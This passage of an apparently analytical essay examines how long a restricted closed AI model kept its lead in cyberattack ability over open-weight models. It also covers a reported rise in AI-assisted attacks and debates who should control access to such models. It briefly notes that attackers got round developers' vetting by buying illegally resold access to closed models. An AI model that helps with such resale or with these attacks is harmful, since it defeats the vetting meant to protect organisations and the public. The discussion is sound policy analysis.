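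Mythos 5 came out on June 9, so its lead in this kind of attack lasted about four and a half months if measured to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, or up to almost six months if measured to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI did not compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI rated Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests, so a model that matches Mythos 5 can probably match Mythos Preview too. If so, Mythos Preview's lead lasted at most from April 7 until October or November, or about six and a half to eight months.

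That estimate covers only attacks on simulated networks. The lead may not be over in exploit development, which AISI's December tests did not measure. Mythos Preview had made its largest advance in that skill, and Kimi K3 had done badly at it in July.

Open models may stay a few months behind closed ones while both become more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into the well-secured network that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to break into. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of late 2026. Defenders who used the time before open models last caught up to repair simple faults will therefore need the next such period for harder work.

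### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Attackers were already using AI before they had a model as capable as Mythos Preview. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but of familiar kinds, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

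The rise began before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so weaker models must have been enough to start it. This counts against the idea that withholding the strongest model stops attackers from using AI effectively. Structured access also fails when customers illegally resell it, because the developer has vetted the customer but not the person sending the requests. Developers can close these accounts when they notice them, but resellers can open new ones.

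Supporters of restriction can point out that the attacks were of familiar kinds. If every criminal had been able to use Mythos Preview without safeguards from April, some might have developed exploits that ordinary precautions would not have stopped. Epoch AI's findings make this plausible, but the absence of such attacks could have other causes. Many organisations still neglect basic precautions, so criminals may not have needed better methods.

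Organisations outside Project Glasswing could also follow the NCSC's advice, because installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping records of activity do not require a restricted model. AISI's December tests also suggest that such precautions help, since neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 broke into the network that had no known weaknesses. Restricting Mythos Preview gave everyone more time to take these precautions. But most organisations would benefit only if they used that time to do so, and the NCSC's findings suggest that many had not.

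### Who gets to be a defender

Structured access gives the developer power over who may use its model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, and now also depend on which models an AI company lets them use. The advantage can be large. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, said the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. A smaller competitor without access would have had to match that pace with older models.

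Most of the launch partners were very large companies. The first prices also favoured customers with large budgets, though the free credits reduced this advantage. Anthropic did not name the 150 organisations it added in June, so an unsuccessful applicant could not easily tell whether a competitor had been treated better.

People without access to the model can still benefit from it. When Microsoft repairs Windows or volunteers repair Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer. Giving access first to the makers of widely used software is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, and probably would have been even if Anthropic had ignored its own interests. It does less for a hospital or town council running old or custom-built software that no partner maintains.

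Shevlane anticipated the complaint about power and gave two answers. The first is that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others use it, so publication is democratic only in a limited sense. The second is that powerful organisations may gain most from a tool that everyone can have. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal right to arrest people. Workplace surveillance software likewise helps employers more than employees, who cannot use it to monitor their bosses.

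These answers work better for surveillance than for cybersecurity. A small organisation needs no special legal authority to use a model to find flaws in its own software, so it does lose something when a developer refuses it access. Shevlane's more useful suggestion is that someone other than the developer should decide who gets access. Governments could set the rules, or an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who may use them.

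Anthropic said in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body would have no sales to protect and could give all applicants the same reasons for its decisions and the same right of appeal. But it would be an attractive target for thieves if it held several companies' model weights. As of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still grants access through its own verification programmes.
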